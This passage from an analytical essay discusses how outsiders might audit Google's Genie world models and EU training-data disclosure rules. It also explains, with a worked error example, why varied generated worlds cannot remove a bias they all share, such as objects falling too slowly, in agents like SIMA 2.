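To test the model's memory, the tester notes the objects in a place, leaves for 15, 45, 90 or 150 seconds, then returns and counts what has changed. In other sessions, the tester keeps the place in view for the same length of time, because objects may drift even while someone is watching. Parker-Holder and Fruchter's description suggests that more will change after absences of over a minute. Outsiders couldn't test this when public sessions ended after 60 seconds. According to Mynavi News, Google has since extended Genie 3 sessions to as much as three minutes,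 which is long enough for the test, but Genie 4's one-minute limit is still too short.

Genie 4 is also harder to audit because a tester who sees a traffic light change can't tell whether the world model produced the change or Gemini steered the scene toward it. Google could run the same test with the steering switched off.

Agents may also train in a different model from the public one. Google made the published Genie 2 examples with a slower, higher-quality version than the one that runs in real time. An outside audit of Project Genie therefore might not apply to the worlds in which SIMA 2 practiced.

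A player can confirm that a pattern exists but usually can't tell where it came from. To find out whether the ghost came from horror games, someone would have to search the training clips for such games or retrain the model without them. An outsider can't calculate the round-trip residual or flow instability either. The player also has to suspect a pattern before testing for it, whereas someone with the footage could look for unexpected ones.

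### What EU disclosure rules could add

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. On an official template, they list the types and approximate amounts of data and their main sources, including large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites. The summary that Google (2026) published for its Gemma 4 models also lists the provider, any earlier model they build on, and their EU release date. It isn't clear whether the duty covers Genie, because that depends on whether a world model counts as general-purpose and whether Google offers Genie on the EU market. In February 2026, Starling Lab (2026) reported that users had to be in the United States to access Genie 3. A completed summary might reveal whether Genie learned from game footage, but Google wouldn't have to report on the template how many falls are in slow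 motion or how many attempts end in failure.

### Why variety doesn't remove a shared pattern

Google's main argument for these worlds is their variety. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe the shortage of rich and diverse environments as a bottleneck in training general agents. In *Genie 3*, Ball and Spencer (2025) argue that the model lets developers train agents in an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments. A developer can ask for a candy store, a canyon or a flooded street without building any of them, and add an unexpected event that would be dangerous to stage in reality. SIMA 2's better scores in the natural worlds suggest that this variety has some value.

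Variety works well against errors that differ from world to world. Suppose an agent learns the right moment to grab a falling object, and each generated world teaches it a slightly wrong moment:

timing error in world *i* = *b* + *eᵢ*.

Here *b* is an error that all the worlds share, and *eᵢ* is specific to one world and averages zero. If the agent learns the average timing over *n* independent worlds, the world-specific part typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. With a shared error of 0.5 seconds and a typical world-specific error of 0.4 seconds, training in 100 worlds reduces the world-specific error to about 0.04 seconds, but the shared error stays at 0.5 seconds however many worlds are used.

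Variety can even strengthen an agent's reliance on a shared pattern. Developers want variety because it teaches the agent to ignore whatever changes between places, such as the color of the walls, and to rely on what stays the same. But if objects fall slowly in every candy store and canyon, the agent also learns to rely on slow falling. Testing it in new Genie worlds won't expose the problem, because the habit works there too.

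To remove a shared pattern, a developer has to vary the pattern itself, which is only possible once someone has found it. Text prompts may not be enough. Before further training, for example, Wan2.2 did not follow the strength of gravity requested in its prompts. A simpler way to vary the speed of motion is to let the agent act on every frame in some sessions and on every second frame in others. The world then seems to run at different speeds, and the agent has to judge the speed from the picture.

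Adding worlds from other sources would help protect against patterns that nobody has identified. SIMA 2 already has some protection because it learned its basic skills in conventional games with physics engines. Adding a second video generator might help less, since generators can share a fault. In the ball-drop test, all six models made objects fall too slowly.
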